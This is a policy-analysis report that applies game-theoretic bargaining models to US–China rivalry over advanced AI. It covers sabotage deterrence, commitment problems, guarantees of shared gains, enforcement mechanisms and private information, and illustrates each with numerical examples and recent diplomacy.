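Spreading AI facilities across many sites makes a first strike less likely to succeed. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an attacker had to disable 100 sites and had an independent 99% chance of disabling each one, the whole strike would succeed only 37% of the time. The leader could also move its work to hardened sites or spread it over more sites. Delaney answers that computing power is now highly concentrated, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that China might catch up in the meantime. If he is right, the threat of a strike could by itself cause part of the delay that a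 strike would.

Another problem is the lack of a clear threshold. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a leader can advance in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. A step that lowers the laggard's chance of winning by two percentage points lowers its expected payoff by 0.016, much less than a strike would. Ten such steps lower it by 0.16. A laggard that considers each step separately never attacks, while one that looks ahead may attack at the first. Delaney replies that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Mild sabotage can also show the leader where the threshold lies before either side does anything drastic. David Abecassis of MIRI has written about the changes MAIM would need to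 meet the conditions for deterrence.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Rendall and colleagues cite an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they allow that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In the running example, if the laggard's loss from a war would be five times the value of the prize, a 3.2% chance of war is enough to cancel the whole gain from a successful strike.

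Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Each would watch the other with near-paranoid attention, and a state that expected to reach superintelligence before its rival could react might hurry, since superintelligence would let it block any attack. Delaney thinks that China would probably accept limits on its own AI programme in return for an American slowdown, which would give both governments an alternative to war. Such a deal would require inspection, which he considers necessary for any lasting arrangement of this kind.

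The two camps would therefore adjust the four quantities in opposite directions. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and forgo the strongest cybersecurity. Both measures lower the cost of an attack or make it more likely to work. In the running example, that makes the threat more credible but can prevent a settlement, because no deal exists if the strike's cost is below 0.04.

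### From sabotage to cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, each of which adds something to the one before. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Sabotage is each country's dominant strategy, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. In the MAIM proposal, by contrast, the threat of sabotage leads to restraint.

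Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. Repetition may not help here if a breakthrough could leave the loser too weak to punish anyone in the next round.

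Cooperation becomes possible again only when Root adds cumulative risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. The following table illustrates the mechanism with one country's payoffs, which are invented for this report.

| | No shared risk | Loss of 1.5 if anyone sabotages | Loss of 1.5 for each country that sabotages |
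|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It alone sabotages | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Its rival alone sabotages | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both sabotage | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first column shows a prisoner's dilemma and the second a coordination game. In the third, each country's own sabotage adds to the danger, and cooperation is better whatever the rival does. How the risk accumulates therefore matters as much as its size.

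Katzke and Futerman include the dangers of war and of losing control from the start, so they find a trust dilemma where Root first finds a prisoner's dilemma. They and Root disagree mainly about whether governments will give these dangers enough weight before they choose.

### Three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes three ways to avert an attack, each of which affects a different part of the strike rule. Protection lowers the chance of success, threats raise the cost, and rewards make leaving the leader alone more attractive. In the running example, with an 80% chance of success and a cost of 0.05, the leader could prevent the strike in any of the following ways. The last column excludes the cost of the measure itself.

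| Measure | What would stop the strike | Leader expects from the race |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | A chance of success below 31% | 0.54 |
| Threat | Expected retaliation of a further 0.078 | 0.54 |
| A loser's share that an attacker also receives | 30% | 0.44 |
| A loser's share that an attack cancels | 24% | 0.46 |

All four leave the leader better off than the 0.41 it expects if the laggard strikes. Protection and threats look best, but protection costs money, and threats are weaker if the attacker may stay hidden. If the victim could trace only half of all attacks, the punishment would have to reduce the attacker's payoff by 0.156 to have the same effect. A loser's share can work even if nobody can trace the attack, provided that the laggard trusts the winner to hand it over. But the leader then has to promise 30% instead of 24%, because nobody can cancel the attacker's share.

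Several RAND researchers put protection first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and above all make their societies and AI systems hard to disrupt. A promise would change none of the four quantities unless breaking it brought a penalty, and Mazarr agrees that promises would not be enough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race develops, rather than to win or slow it.

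In the running example, protection leads the states to race, which its supporters may not want. Once a strike is no longer worthwhile, the leader again asks for 75% of the joint project and the laggard for 31%. These shares total more than 100%, so the narrow range for a deal disappears. The leader is better off, but both states face a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%.

Mueller suggests shared technology as the reward. Unlike a promise of money after the race, it improves the laggard's position immediately. If it raised the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to just over 42%, the laggard would no longer benefit from a strike to restore parity, and the leader would still have an expected payoff of 0.44. However, the leader would be giving up most of its lead, and in the Armstrong model a leader is less careful when its lead is smaller.

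## Shifting power and the size of the guarantee that prevents war

The leader owes the laggard its share only after winning, when the laggard can do little if the leader refuses. An offer that looks generous today may therefore be worth nothing, even if the leader makes it in good faith.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys resources, so some division of what exists beforehand would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gives is that states hide their strength and bluff about it. He also shows that war can break out between states that hide nothing, if one of them is growing stronger.

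The rising state can promise its rival good terms now, but once it is stronger it can demand better ones for itself, and no higher authority will enforce the promise. This is the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's motives. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight now.

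Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but once stronger, it could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies the argument to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more dangerous than hidden information.

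### The condition for war

The running example settles everything in a single race, so it cannot show a promise losing its force over time. To show that, we use a second set of numbers, which are also illustrative, not estimates. Two states divide a pie of 1 in every period, forever. The laggard would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but with probability only 0.1 from the next period on, when the leader has advanced AI. (These are the odds of winning a war, not the AI race.) The winner takes the whole pie in every period, and war reduces the laggard's payoff by 0.1 in every period, whether it wins or loses. The discount factor, δ, is 0.9, so next period's pie counts for 90% as much as today's.

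The options are easiest to compare by their average value per period. In that average, today has a weight of 1 − δ, or 10%, and all later periods together have a weight of δ, or 90%.

- War now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
- Peace is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

The second line assumes that the leader gives up all of today's pie. The leader gives nothing later, because the laggard could then get only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 by fighting and has no other way to force the leader to share. The laggard therefore fights now. If war is also worth 0.4 to the leader, both states would have preferred a permanent 45/55 split to war, but the leader cannot commit to one.

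Now suppose that something guarantees the laggard a fraction g of all later pies. Peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9g, which matches the value of war when g is one third. In general, the smallest sufficient guarantee is

g = (q − k − (1 − δ)) / δ,

where q is the laggard's present chance of winning and k is the cost of war. The leader would gladly pay this. It would keep two thirds of the later pies, worth 0.6 on average, instead of getting 0.4 from war. If it gave up nothing today, the guarantee would have to be 44%.

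The formula leaves out the laggard's later chance of winning because that chance instead determines how much of the third the laggard could get without a guarantee. If the later chance is 43%, the laggard could get about a third by fighting, so the leader would have to offer that much anyway. In this example, a fall from 50% to 43% therefore does not lead to war, but a larger fall does unless there is a guarantee.

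In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses a version more favourable to the declining state, which makes the offers and keeps everything beyond what its rival could get by fighting. Suppose war destroys a fifth of every pie, so that fighting now is again worth 0.4 to the laggard. Later, the leader could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting, which leaves the laggard 0.28. Peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.35 to the laggard, which is less than 0.4, so it still fights.

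Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the surplus that peace preserves. For very patient states, if war destroys a fraction d of the pie, it breaks out when the chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the pie and 25 if it destroys a fifth. If war destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, so no shift is large enough to cause war.

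The same threshold applies to the advantage of striking first, measured as the difference between a state's odds of winning when it attacks first and when its rival does. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power.

The state that leads in AI can also be the one in decline, and the formula gives another reason for Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker. If such a state expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 90% to 50%, it faces the same 40-point fall as the laggard. But war now is worth 0.8 to it. To prevent war, its rival would have to guarantee it 78% of all later pies, even though the two would soon be equals.

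### Patience and speed

Patience often helps players cooperate in repeated games, but here it makes war more likely:

| Discount factor | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | None |
| 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 39% |

Today's pie is all the leader can give the laggard before power shifts. At a discount factor of 0.6, that pie has a weight of 0.4, which equals the value of war, so the laggard can accept it even if it expects nothing later. A patient laggard gives today's pie little weight and cares mostly about later ones, and war offers it a chance to secure those while it is still strong.

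If the laggard's chance of winning falls by the same 40 points, but gradually, at 5 points per period over eight periods, no guarantee is necessary, even at a discount factor of 0.9. The leader gives the laggard 85% of the first pie, 80% of the second and so on, and each share makes up for the power the laggard loses in that period. A sudden shift eight periods from now would not remove the need for a guarantee, because the laggard could take its shares until then and attack just before the shift.

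States may also differ in their patience. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) finds that this can cause war where equally patient states would have reached a deal, and that the danger arises when a rising state cares less about the future than its declining rival does. In the example, a leader with a discount factor of 0.6 values two thirds of the later pies at only 0.4, and would gain nothing from avoiding war if it also had to give up all of today's pie. It would rather give up less now and promise more later, but the laggard cannot count on those later concessions.

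Chadefaux guesses that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would fit that description if the United States pulled ahead in AI. However, he warns that nobody can observe a state's discount factor directly, and that linking patience to type of government is risky.

### When AI makes the pie larger

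So far the pie has stayed the same size. Suppose instead that AI makes every pie after today's ten times as large if peace holds, and that the laggard still loses a tenth of whatever pie there is if war breaks out.

If war permanently prevents the growth, fighting is still worth 0.4. Peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 10g, so a guarantee of 3.3% is enough to prevent war, because a thirtieth of a pie of 10 is as large as a third of a pie of 1.

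If the victor gets the enlarged pies instead, war is worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.64, and the guarantee rises to 39%. This is more than the laggard needed without any growth. War no longer destroys the surplus that made peace attractive, so the two states are fighting over a larger prize at the same odds. Growth also makes today's pie, the one thing the leader can hand over at once, trivial in comparison with what comes later. (If the cost of war stayed at 0.1 while the pie grew, the guarantee would be 48%.)

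Between these extremes, the guarantee depends on how long a war would delay the growth:

| Delay caused by the war | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 5 periods | 25% |
| 10 periods | 16% |
| 20 periods | 8% |
| Permanent | 3% |

A promise of abundance therefore makes a small guarantee sufficient only if the laggard believes that fighting would destroy the abundance or delay it for a long time. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories and killed the people who understood them might do that, but a limited attack on data centres probably would not.

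### Shares that pay and shares that change power

A leader may be able to reassure the laggard by changing the balance of power instead of making a promise. Fearon noticed that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. Chadefaux builds on this idea with a model that separates *benefits*, which states want for their own sake, from *capabilities*, which only affect who would win a war. He proves that if states can trade capabilities freely, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the example, the leader would hand over enough capabilities to keep the laggard's later chance of winning at about 43%, and the laggard could then obtain its third by itself.

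He gives historical cases. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was on course to overtake Britain's, agreed to limits and scrapped ships it had already begun to build. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, put French and German coal and steel, which any war would depend on, under a common authority and let Germany's economy grow. Of the two, the Community is more like a joint AI project.

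Chadefaux also explains why such trades can fail. States cannot hand over experience or morale. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come only in large units. Money is both a benefit and a capability, because a government can spend it on living standards or on weapons. A rising state may refuse to reassure a rival if that means giving up growth. His example is China, which might not slow its economy just to calm its neighbours.

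Concessions can also make the recipient stronger, so that it demands more. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing territory. In each period, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. The current division determines each state's odds of winning a war in the next period. If these odds change smoothly with territory, the states never fight. The proposing state takes territory gradually, keeping each demand just small enough that the other prefers conceding to fighting.

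Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, with the same cost of war and discount factor as before. Starting from an equal split, the first state takes one percentage point of the territory per period, and after fifty periods the other has nothing left. At a discount factor of 0.6, it takes four points per period, because a less patient opponent gives less weight to later losses. If territory matters less for power, so that ten points of territory change the chance of winning by only five points, the process stops when the first state holds 70%.

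War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gains territory on the far side of a mountain range. Fearon finds that a jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient enough. Powell objects that this result depends on modeling war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with the benefits of an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits in every period, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is certain to cause war.

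The benefits that a leader might share differ greatly in how they affect power:

| What the laggard receives | Effect on its power | Risk in the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and consumer services | Slight | The leader can stop supplying them |
| Dividends | Depends on what it buys | Payment may stop, or pay for weapons |
| Online access to models | Lasts as long as the access | The leader can cut it off when it matters most |
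| Chips and data centres on its own soil | Lasting, and builds up gradually | The laggard may use them to overtake |
| A copy of the best model | Lasting, and arrives all at once | A jump in power that alarms the leader |

A share that only provides income leaves the commitment problem unchanged, because the laggard is no better able to insist on the next payment. A share that adds to the laggard's power helps it secure later payments, but the leader then has to worry about what a stronger laggard will demand. Delivering chips in small batches is closer to Fearon's smooth case than handing over a model is. A veto over the leader's training runs would instead slow the growth of the leader's power, for as long as the leader respected the veto.

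### Would advanced AI shift power that far?

The example assumes that AI cuts the laggard's chance of winning a war from 50% to 10%. Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI will not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a shift that large is unlikely between nuclear powers. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores all at once, which would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could control people's minds, but he regards it as fanciful.

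North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. In such a conflict, how much a state cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its conventional strength, so a laggard defending its independence could outbid a much richer leader by accepting more risk.

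If Fearon is right, the guarantee shrinks for two reasons. The laggard's power falls less, so it can obtain more of what it needs without help. War also costs more. At a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth only 0.1, and the laggard needs no guarantee. The argument about cost is weaker for a covert attack on a data centre, which might never lead to nuclear war. Fearon also accepts that AGI could help a state to seize disputed territory that is not vital.

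Deterrence may also become more expensive, since he expects states to spend heavily on restoring any security that AI undermines. Powell shows that such spending can itself be a reason for war, if a state would rather remove a threat than pay to deter it forever. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who wondered in 1953 whether the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to start a war. If the laggard has to spend 0.1 per period on deterrence and expects a war to end that expense, the guarantee it needs rises from 33% to 44%.

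The main reply to Fearon is Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. Suppose the laggard's government thinks AI will probably leave the balance of power unchanged, but sees some chance that its odds of winning a war will fall to 10%. When it expects war to cost 0.1, it attacks if it puts that chance above 17%. At a cost of 0.3 it attacks only above 44%, and at 0.4 it never does. A mistaken belief about AI can therefore cause a war only if leaders also expect the cost of war to be fairly low, which nuclear weapons make harder to believe.

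Sarah Kreps draws a different lesson from the importance of beliefs. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Under Powell's condition, however, war is easier to avoid when power shifts slowly. Speed would help only if it reduced exaggerated fears by more than it sped up the real shift in power.

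## Discounting a promised share for delay and broken commitments

A guarantee can prevent a war or support a joint project only if the laggard believes in it. The running example covers that belief with a single number, the delivery factor of 0.8, which combines the risk of never being paid with the cost of waiting:

delivery factor = chance of payment × (discount factor)^(years of delay)

The delay is how much later the gains arrive from the joint project than from a race. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a two-year delay leaves 90% of a share's value, so a delivery factor of 0.8 implies an 89% chance that the partner delivers the share. A delay of four and a half years would bring the factor below 0.8 even if delivery were certain. A patient state loses less from the delay, but its patience does not offset the loss if the partner never delivers. Patience can also make preventive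 war more attractive.

### How much trust a deal needs

If both states apply the same delivery factor, the shares they require are:

| Delivery factor | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.7% | 100.0% | 140.7% |
| 0.8 | 30.6% | 75.0% | 105.6% |
| 0.9 | 27.2% | 66.7% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 60.0% | 84.4% |

A deal becomes possible at a factor of about 0.845, so the example fails by a small margin.

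The two states may have different doubts. If the leader hosts the project, starts it on time and controls the bank account, it can be sure of its own share. It then needs 60%, while the laggard still needs 31%, so both would accept a deal that gives the laggard between 31% and 40%. A deal would be possible even if the laggard counted on only 61% of what it was promised.

The leader can't always make up for distrust by promising more, because the chance that it keeps a promise depends on the promise's size. A laggard that expects the leader to keep its word half the time could ask for 49% of the prize instead of 24%. But a leader that would give up 24% to keep its good name may not give up 49%, and the laggard knows this. Beyond some point, a larger promise is worth less to the laggard than a smaller one, unless breaking it carries a penalty.

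### When repetition enforces a promise

The prospect of future dealings can deter players from breaking promises. Under the *folk theorem* of game theory, roughly stated, players who meet repeatedly with no known last round, and who care enough about the future, can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could get if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. Each keeps its promises because the others would punish it for breaking them.

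Suppose a joint project yields 1 every year and the leader owes the laggard 0.3 of it. The leader keeps 0.7 a year if it pays. If it stops paying, it gets the whole 1 this year, but the laggard then withdraws its scientists, chips and business. If the project yields only 0.5 a year without them, the leader is better off paying when its discount factor is at least 0.6. If the project yields 0.65, that threshold rises to 0.86. If it yields 0.7 or more, the leader won't pay however patient it is, because it earns at least as much without the laggard as it keeps after paying.

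In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is last. They betray each other in that round because there is no later round in which to be punished. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they betray each other there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Abraham and colleagues extend the RAND game to a case between these two. In every round, the countries choose between care and acceleration, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game. If it doesn't, they get an interim return, such as the profit from ordinary improvements in AI, and play again. The chance of another round acts as a discount factor.

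In one version each country picks a strategy at the start and keeps to it, so nobody punishes anybody. Mutual care is then stable if the interim return from care exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

(chance that AGI arrives this round / chance that it does not) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With the earlier numbers, accelerating alone adds 0.2 to the payoff through better odds and subtracts 0.1 through added danger, so the last bracket is 0.1. Care must then yield 0.1 more per round than acceleration if each round has a 50% chance of being the last, but only 0.011 more if that chance is 10%.

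In the other version, which game theorists call a *grim trigger*, both countries are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Care takes less to sustain in this version, because a country that accelerates has better odds for only one round and then faces the danger until the end. The following table assumes that mutual acceleration yields the same interim return as mutual care. A negative number means that care can last even if accelerating alone is more profitable by that amount.

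| Chance that a round is the last | Extra return that care needs, no punishment | Extra return that care needs, grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | −0.089 |
| 25% | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.800 |

The grim trigger works only if each country can see what the other did, and it is most useful while AGI is still far away. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival constant, but concede that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both countries know that it will pass 50% in a certain round and stay above that level. If care has no advantage in interim returns, both will accelerate from that round on. Threatening to withdraw cooperation is then useless in the round before, because there will be no later cooperation to withdraw, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The countries will take care in the early rounds only if it is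 profitable without the threat of punishment, so the earlier figure of 0.011 applies again.

A decisive prize also weakens punishment after the race. In the RAND game, the loser receives its payoff, B, automatically. If B is instead a share that the winner has to hand over, the earlier rounds cannot make it do so, because they are over. In the yearly-payments example, a decisive AI raises what the leader can earn alone from 0.5 towards 1, so the laggard's withdrawal stops mattering. Repetition can therefore support restraint during a race much better than it can support payment afterwards. Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence weakens this conclusion, because a loser that keeps its weapons may still be able to punish a winner that defaults.

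### Paying early and owning a part

Bova and colleagues reason that firms that gain a great deal from a windfall clause have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit to it. That is true before the race, but afterwards the winner has an incentive to get out of the commitment, so the arrangements have to be in place early and be hard to undo.

The simplest is to pay in instalments. Suppose the laggard thinks that each year there is a 10% chance that the leader stops paying for good. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, the schedule of payments makes a large difference:

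| Schedule | Fraction the laggard counts on | Share it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after ten years | 35% | 70% |
| Ten equal yearly payments | 59% | 42% |
| Half at the start, the rest in ten yearly payments | 79% | 31% |

A leader that intends to pay in full needs 60% for itself, so only the third schedule permits a deal. But that schedule requires the leader to pay half of the laggard's share before the project has earned anything. The laggard could then break its own commitment by taking the money and going back to racing.

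Equity is another way to give the laggard something from the start. Under Bostrom's plan, a rival government would own its shares before AGI existed, so to deny it the gains the host would have to confiscate property, not just withhold a gift. Confiscation would alarm the other shareholders, some of them powerful people in the host country. Bostrom compares this to companies that take prominent local families as partners when they build in countries with weak courts. He also proposes placing data centres and intellectual property abroad, where other governments could seize or keep them. In a simple model, the host confiscates only if the rival's stake is worth more than the assets the host would lose. Bostrom admits that the temptation to confiscate would be strong. An AGI company would employ few people for its value and might be blamed for unemployment, so it would have fewer defenders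 than an arms manufacturer.

However, the right to buy shares at a fair market price gives a government little reason to close its own programme, because the price already includes the expected gains and paying it leaves the government no richer on average. Once the government owns the shares, it does lose by sabotaging the company, unless it sells them first. Bostrom's illustrative limit of 20% for any one country is also below the 24% that the laggard in the example would want as a gift even if it trusted the project completely. With square-root utility and the usual delivery factor, the laggard would accept 9%, which is within the limit.

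### Free copies and scarce machines

Goldstein and Salib make sharing look much easier than this, since copying a model costs almost nothing. But they also propose that the two countries split the computing power for running models roughly equally, which they call perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan. A chip can't run both countries' copies at once, so sharing computing power means taking it from someone or building more.

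Suppose both countries have the same model, but the leader owns 80% of the machines. If the gains are proportional to the number of copies at work, the laggard gets 20% of them, which is less than the 31% it needs. An equal split would require the leader to hand over three eighths of its machines. If each country's gains instead rise with the square root of its computing power, the laggard gets a third of the total without receiving any machines, so free copying of the model is enough to meet the 31% threshold.

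So the claim that cheap copying makes sharing easy depends on how quickly additional copies lose their value. It is plausible for medical advice, since a country needs only so many consultations, but much less plausible for a war or a research race in which the side with more copies wins. Goldstein and Salib's remark about a country with 10,000 times fewer copies suggests that they are thinking of this competitive kind of use, where their argument about copying gives only limited support to the claim.

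An AI model costs little to copy, so the leader can share a new one the day it is finished, which removes most of the delay. The leader also can't take back a copy that the laggard holds. But a copy of this year's model doesn't guarantee next year's. Continuous online access keeps the laggard up to date, but the leader can end it within minutes. Machines in the laggard's own territory are far harder to cut off, so they make the laggard more likely to receive its share than online access does. They also take years to build, so the laggard has to wait, and they eventually need replacing, so it still depends on the leader for new chips unless it can make its own.

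### Control and custody

Joint control makes it harder for the host to change the terms alone, but each state can use its veto to hold up the project as well as to protect its share. Suppose the delivery factor of 0.8 reflects only the risk of non-payment, and that shared control raises the chance of payment to 95%. If disputes delay the project by one year, the factor rises to 0.90 and a deal is possible. If they delay it by three years, the factor is 0.81, which is too low for a deal. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the delay is no more than about 2.3 years.

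A vote also gives a country little control if the host's soldiers guard the building. Bostrom therefore suggests a technical safeguard. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines, so a single rival would need five allies. A rival that could stop the project alone would have a stronger guarantee, but also a means of blackmail.

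Such a switch could work even after AI arrives, when most other punishments have lost their force. Let z be the share that the host owes. If the host pays, it keeps 1 − z. If it refuses, it gets nothing if the switch works and keeps everything if the switch fails. With linear utility, the host pays as long as the probability that the switch works is at least z, so a 31% chance is enough to protect a 31% share. This calculation favours the switch, because it assumes that the host has no other data centres and can't remove the switch in advance. A host that planned to default would presumably secure other data centres and remove the switch first.

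The remaining option is for the leader to deposit assets with a third party, such as a neutral state, which would hand them to the laggard on default. The leader then gains by defaulting only if the unpaid share is worth more than the deposit. If the prize is ten times as large as everything the leader now owns, a 31% share is worth about three times its present wealth, which is more than it could deposit. The third party would instead have to hold part of the project, such as shares, keys or a copy of the model. That protects the laggard only if the leader can't intimidate the third party, which is doubtful if AI makes the leader as powerful as the laggard fears.

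### What governments had promised by the end of 2026

None of the commitments that the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 promises either country a share of the other's gains from AI. Their September agreement comes closest. It set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but it does not oblige either country to share those benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts.

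Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it.

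American policy favours restricting computing power over sharing it. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the measure, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that he wanted China to have only older chips and that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. These positions are hard to reconcile with an equal division of computing power, and the second would stop American companies from adding to the overseas data centres that a foreign government might hold as security. Washington licenses sales of some chips, the most advanced being Nvidia's H200, but selling chips at the market price does not count as sharing the gains.

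The milestones in the American government's accord with AI companies all concern safety, and none commits the companies to sharing benefits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones agreed on 3 December as an external auditor and internal controls to keep models from behaving unexpectedly, with a committee of each company's board to review compliance.

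The safety measures may still be worth having, but in the running example a safer race also weakens the case for a joint project. If guardrails lowered the race's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% and changed nothing else, the laggard would need 33% of the project and the leader 80%, for a total of 113% instead of 106%. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants roughly this arrangement, in which the two countries manage the risks together while the United States keeps its lead. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Trump's remark in the same article that "whoever wins SI wins" gives Cui's view some support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers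 a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Smaller agreements could build the trust that a larger one needs. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that both governments may start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, for this reason. The United States and China have extended their trade truce, but only until 10 January 2027. Keeping promises about soybeans would be some evidence of good faith, but the temptation to break a promise grows with the amount at stake, and a third of the gains from advanced AI would be worth far more than a soybean harvest.

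## Bargaining when capabilities are secret

A deal can fail even if both states trust each other to keep it. With a delivery factor of 1, the joint project in the running example is worth 0.90 and the race 0.76, so an agreement leaves 0.14 to divide. To divide it, each state needs to know what the other would get by refusing. Much of that is *private information*, known to only one side, because a government knows more about its own laboratories than its rival does.

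### The offer and the refusal

Suppose that the laggard is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning a race, or strong, with a 50% chance. The laggard knows which it is and the leader does not. Utility is linear. Racing is worth 0.22 to a weak laggard and 0.38 to a strong one, so the first needs 24% of the project and the second 42%. The leader makes one offer, and the two states race if the laggard refuses it. The leader's payoffs are:

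| Leader offers | Laggard is weak | Laggard is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.68 | 0.38 (it refuses, and they race) |
| 42% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Compared with the high offer, the low offer gains the leader 0.16 if the laggard is weak and loses it 0.14 if the laggard is strong. The leader therefore prefers the low offer if it thinks the probability that the laggard is weak is above 0.14/(0.14 + 0.16), or 47%. A strong laggard refuses that offer and races. A leader that is 60% sure the laggard is weak expects 0.56 from the low offer and 0.52 from the high one, so it makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of a race. If it had known that the laggard was strong, both sides would have preferred any share between 42% and 58% to a race.

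The leader can't find out whether a laggard is strong by asking, because both weak and strong laggards will claim to be strong. A weak laggard gains 0.16 if the leader believes the claim. The leader has the same reason to exaggerate its own strength, because it saves 0.16 if it convinces a laggard whose chances are 50% that they are only 30%.

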